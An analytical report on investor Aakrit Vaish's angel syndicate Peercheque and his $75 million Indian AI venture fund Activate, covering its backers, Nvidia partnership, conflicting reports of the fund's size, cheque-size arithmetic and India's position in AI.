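A syndicate is a group of individuals who invest together behind a lead investor. Business Standard explained, when the investment platform AngelList was planning to bring syndicates to India, that a syndicate pools money for one specific start-up. Members can turn down any deal, so the lead has to raise money afresh each time. In a venture fund, the limited partners, who supply the money but do not manage it, commit it in advance and the managers choose the companies. The managers can therefore promise money quickly and hold some back for a company's later rounds.

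The World Economic Forum's biography of Vaish calls Peercheque a venture capital firm. But Altss' commercial database entry, *PeerCheque*, says it invests deal by deal with no fixed fund, which fits what Vaish told Sims.

Altss counts 72 investments by Peercheque. Peercheque says, in a description carried by startups.one.gob.es' *Recent News about peercheque*, that Vaish and Sampat wrote personal cheques to more than 80 companies over a decade. These totals and NDTV's 100 probably date from different times and may not count the same cheques. Peercheque's end date is also uncertain. Stackforce's copy of Vaish's profile lists Peercheque from 2022 to 2025, but Altss records an investment in a company called Benne on 1 February 2026. Databases often date a deal by its announcement, so Peercheque may have invested earlier.

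Deal databases confirm several of the investments. StartupIntros' *Bharat Founders Fund* names Peercheque among the investors who put $1.2 million into DigitalPaani, a wastewater-management company, in December 2023. Fundable's *Peercheque* also lists DigitalPaani, along with the bubble-tea chain Boba Bhai and the legal-technology company NyayaNidhi. Briter's *Peercheque* adds a $2 million round for the food company Cookd in July 2025. The databases give the total for each of these two rounds but not Peercheque's share.

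In *Truva Testimonial*, on the syndicate Peercheque's own site, the founder of the AI start-up Truva describes how Peercheque works. The founder, who had known Vaish since 2015, went to him without a settled idea, and they spent months discussing possibilities. Vaish and Sampat introduced the founder to people who could test the chosen idea, then helped decide how much to raise and how to present the company. Truva closed a $3 million round in less than two weeks, with the venture firm Stellaris as lead investor and Peercheque as the second-largest. The account is bound to be favourable because an investor published it, but it shows Vaish working with a founder before there was a product, which later became Activate's whole approach.

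Vaish told Sims that he looks for investments with a chance of a very large outcome, which he calls an "unbounded pursuit", and for people he enjoys being around. The second test probably favours founders he already knows, as with Truva. Neither is specific to AI, and much of his angel portfolio has little to do with it. His long record as an investor is therefore only a partial guide to how he will do with an AI fund, especially as the published lists of companies don't show how much he invested or earned.

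### From Haptik's customers to Activate's backers

Vaish co-founded and co-chairs the Tech Entrepreneurs Association of Mumbai, a non-profit that promotes the city's start-ups. According to NDTV, he also leads the Mumbai branch of H2, which brings technology founders together. The World Economic Forum named him a Young Global Leader in 2023.

These roles gave him regular contact with people who could back a fund, and Haptik's customer list probably helped too. MIT SMR India's *Perplexity’s Srinivas, Paytm’s Sharma, Others Back Aakrit Vaish’s $75 Mn AI Fund* names as backers Vijay Shekhar Sharma, who runs the payments company Paytm, and Harsh Jain, who runs the fantasy-sports company Dream11. Both companies had been Haptik clients. Other backers include Aravind Srinivas, who founded the AI search company Perplexity, and the American venture firm General Catalyst.

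Reports of the fund, Activate, appeared in September 2025, and Vaish formally launched it in a post on X on 3 December. By then the named limited partners included more AI researchers and engineers, such as Ashish Vaswani of Essential AI and Shyamal Anadkat of OpenAI, as well as the venture investors Vinod Khosla of Khosla Ventures and Shailendra Singh of Peak XV. Most of those named are individuals, and their investments do not mean that their employers have invested. The reports do not state how much anyone contributed.

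Vaish's partner in the fund is Pratyush Choudhury, a former Amazon Web Services engineer. Choudhury spent four years at Together Fund, an Indian venture firm, where he worked on investments in AI companies such as Privado and DhiWise. He also runs a community of people who build with generative AI, which has more than 15,000 members according to SuperScout, an investor directory. Activate can meet engineers through this community before they start companies.

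### What Activate offers founders

Activate looks for technical founders, starts working with them before they have formed a company, and aims to be their first professional investor. Indian Startup News' *Activate launches $75 million fund to back India’s early stage AI founders* lists four qualities that the fund values: speed, technical depth, good product judgement and influence, which the fund's founders consider essential for selling to the world from India. Entrepreneur India's *Aakrit Vaish and Pratyush Choudhury Unveil USD 75 Mn Activate Fund* gives the fourth as close support for founders, which the fund would provide rather than look for.

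Activate invests before there is a product, so it has little to judge except the founders. Vaish blames Haptik's early troubles on bad timing, but the fund cannot use sales to tell whether a start-up's market is ready. His approach to hiring gives some idea of how he judges people. He told Sims that values count for 70 percent, aptitude for 20 and skills for 10. He makes an exception for "deep-tech roles", which need expertise from the start, and most of Activate's founders would fall under it.

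In February 2026 Activate announced a partnership with Nvidia. Activate's start-ups get training, technical guidance and computing time on GPUs, according to Angel One's *Activate Partners with NVIDIA to Support Early-Stage AI Startups* (2026). They can also use Nemotron, Nvidia's family of open models, with the training data and ready-made scripts for building AI agents. A small team can adapt one of these models instead of paying to train its own. Nvidia will also help Activate find founders. It expects the resulting applications to run on its hardware and software, so the start-ups are likely customers.

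NDTV reports that Activate is "positioned as" India's first homegrown venture firm built specifically for AI companies. This description is the firm's own marketing and depends on a narrow definition. MIT SMR India counted about 50 AI-focused venture funds in the country in September 2025, and Together Fund was backing AI companies while Choudhury worked there. Google has also joined the venture firm Accel in a programme for Indian AI start-ups at a similarly early stage. In his launch post, Vaish called Activate "India's AI venture fund". People familiar with the fund told Indian Startup News, more modestly, that it was one of the few domestic funds designed to work with technical teams before they form companies.

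### How much money Activate has

Almost every report gives the Activate fund's size as $75 million, but reports differ on whether it had raised that amount. In September 2025 it was still seeking approval from SEBI, India's securities regulator, and was in advanced talks with more investors, according to MIT SMR India. It needed the approval to operate as an alternative investment fund, which SEBI defines as a privately pooled fund set up in India as a trust, company or similar body. Elets News Network's *A New Chapter in AI Funding* (2025) called the $75 million a "target" in its headline and an "initial corpus" (the fund's total pool of money) in its text.

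Reports of the December launch disagreed on whether Activate had already raised its $75 million. CIOL wrote that the fund was "targeting" that amount, while siliconindia's *Aakrit Vaish & Pratyush Choudhury Launch $75 Million AI Venture Fund* reported that it had "secured" it. Two months later, StartupTalky's *Activate and NVIDIA Launch Partnership to Accelerate AI Startup Development* (2026) described $75 million as the "expected" total, but Angel One's account of the same announcement gave it as the fund's current size.

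The $75 million was most likely a target that Activate had partly met by early 2026. Reporters often give a fund's target as its size, but they have little reason to call money already raised "expected". Even a fully raised fund would not have had $75 million in the bank, since limited partners usually promise a sum and pay it in stages as the managers find investments.

### What the cheque sizes mean

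The September reports put the average cheque at $2 million to $4 million, while Activate gave a range of $500,000 to $3 million at its launch. The plan may have changed less than these figures suggest, because the earlier one was an average and came from unnamed people who had spoken to the news site Moneycontrol. But the smallest cheques suit Activate's stated approach better, since two engineers who haven't yet started a company seldom need $2 million.

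Before fees and later rounds, $75 million would pay for about 19 to 37 investments at the earlier cheque sizes, or 25 to 150 at the sizes given at launch. If Activate charges 2 percent a year for ten years, a common arrangement, fees would take $15 million. If it then kept a third of the remainder for follow-on investments, it would have $40 million for first cheques, enough for 13 to 80 companies at the launch sizes. With an average cheque of $1.75 million, the middle of that range, it could back about 23. That would be far fewer companies than Vaish has backed as an angel investor, so each investment would matter more.

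### The first investments

Activate had signed its first term sheet, an outline of an investment's main terms, by September 2025, and was making its first investments when it launched in December. After the Nvidia announcement, SuperScout wrote that the firm had not publicly listed its portfolio companies because it had launched so recently. Start-ups may still have named Activate in their own announcements.

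The eight companies named in the launch reports, including Composio, Emergent and Rapidclaims, were earlier angel investments by Vaish and Choudhury rather than by the fund. Composio makes tools for AI agents, and Emergent's software writes programs from plain-language instructions. Choudhury had also evaluated and funded both in an earlier job, according to MIT SMR India. Those two investments probably reflect his judgement at least as much as Vaish's.

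A full list of Activate's companies would also show whether any receive help from the IndiaAI Mission. Start-ups can apply for the Mission's subsidised GPUs, and Vaish was advising it only months before reports of his fund appeared.

### The argument for Indian AI

Vaish thinks India was late to earlier waves of technology largely because it is a developing economy, but that it is only 1.5 to 2 years behind in AI. He told Sims that young technical teams were already building AI companies for the world market as well as for India. At Activate's launch he predicted that "technical crack teams" would create the country's AI. He has an interest in making this argument because, as a fund manager, he needs investors to believe in Indian start-ups.

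His estimate of the gap is plausible for trained models. GPT-OSS-120B, the OpenAI model in IMPRI's comparison, came out only six months before Sarvam's. But it was not OpenAI's best model even at release, so Sarvam was more than six months behind the frontier.

The gap is much wider in hardware. In ThePrint's *India has built a sovereign AI model. Almost everything underneath is rented* (2026), the network architect Kiran Gajendra points out that Sarvam trained its models on roughly 4,000 Nvidia chips, which India cannot manufacture. Gajendra estimates that a factory for the most advanced chips would take ten years and billions of dollars to build.

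His commercial argument is harder for Vaish to answer. An Indian company with a new frontier model would compete with free versions of American products and with Chinese models that anyone can download. Investors have little reason to fund something so expensive when customers can get a better alternative for free. According to Entrepreneur India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), ChatGPT already had 100 million weekly users in India by February 2026, making the country its second-largest market after the United States. A two-year delay, though short by the standards of earlier technologies, is long when customers can switch to a better product in minutes.

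This argument is much weaker against companies that build applications, because they can use foreign models and benefit each time those models improve. Gajendra himself thinks India is right to compete in applications, where its languages, data and large services industry give it an advantage.

Activate says it is interested in applications, software tools, foundation models, computing and physical infrastructure such as data centres, but its cheques are too small for much of this. The government's roughly $27 million in support for Sarvam is nine times Activate's largest cheque and more than a third of its $75 million fund. Larger investors are paying for the infrastructure. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI investments surge in India as tech leaders convene for Delhi summit* that the American firms Blackstone and AMD are backing new computing capacity in India. The small technical teams Vaish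 backs could plausibly produce applications, tools and specialised models, but a large general model needs far more money than Activate can give them.

Application companies still depend on foreign suppliers. Gajendra recalls that in 2025 an American software provider suddenly cut off a large Indian company to comply with foreign sanctions, and restored service only after a court stepped in. Open models such as Nemotron remove part of this risk, because a start-up can keep its own copy. The start-up would still need chips to run the model, and Activate's arrangement with Nvidia encourages its companies to rely on a single American supplier.
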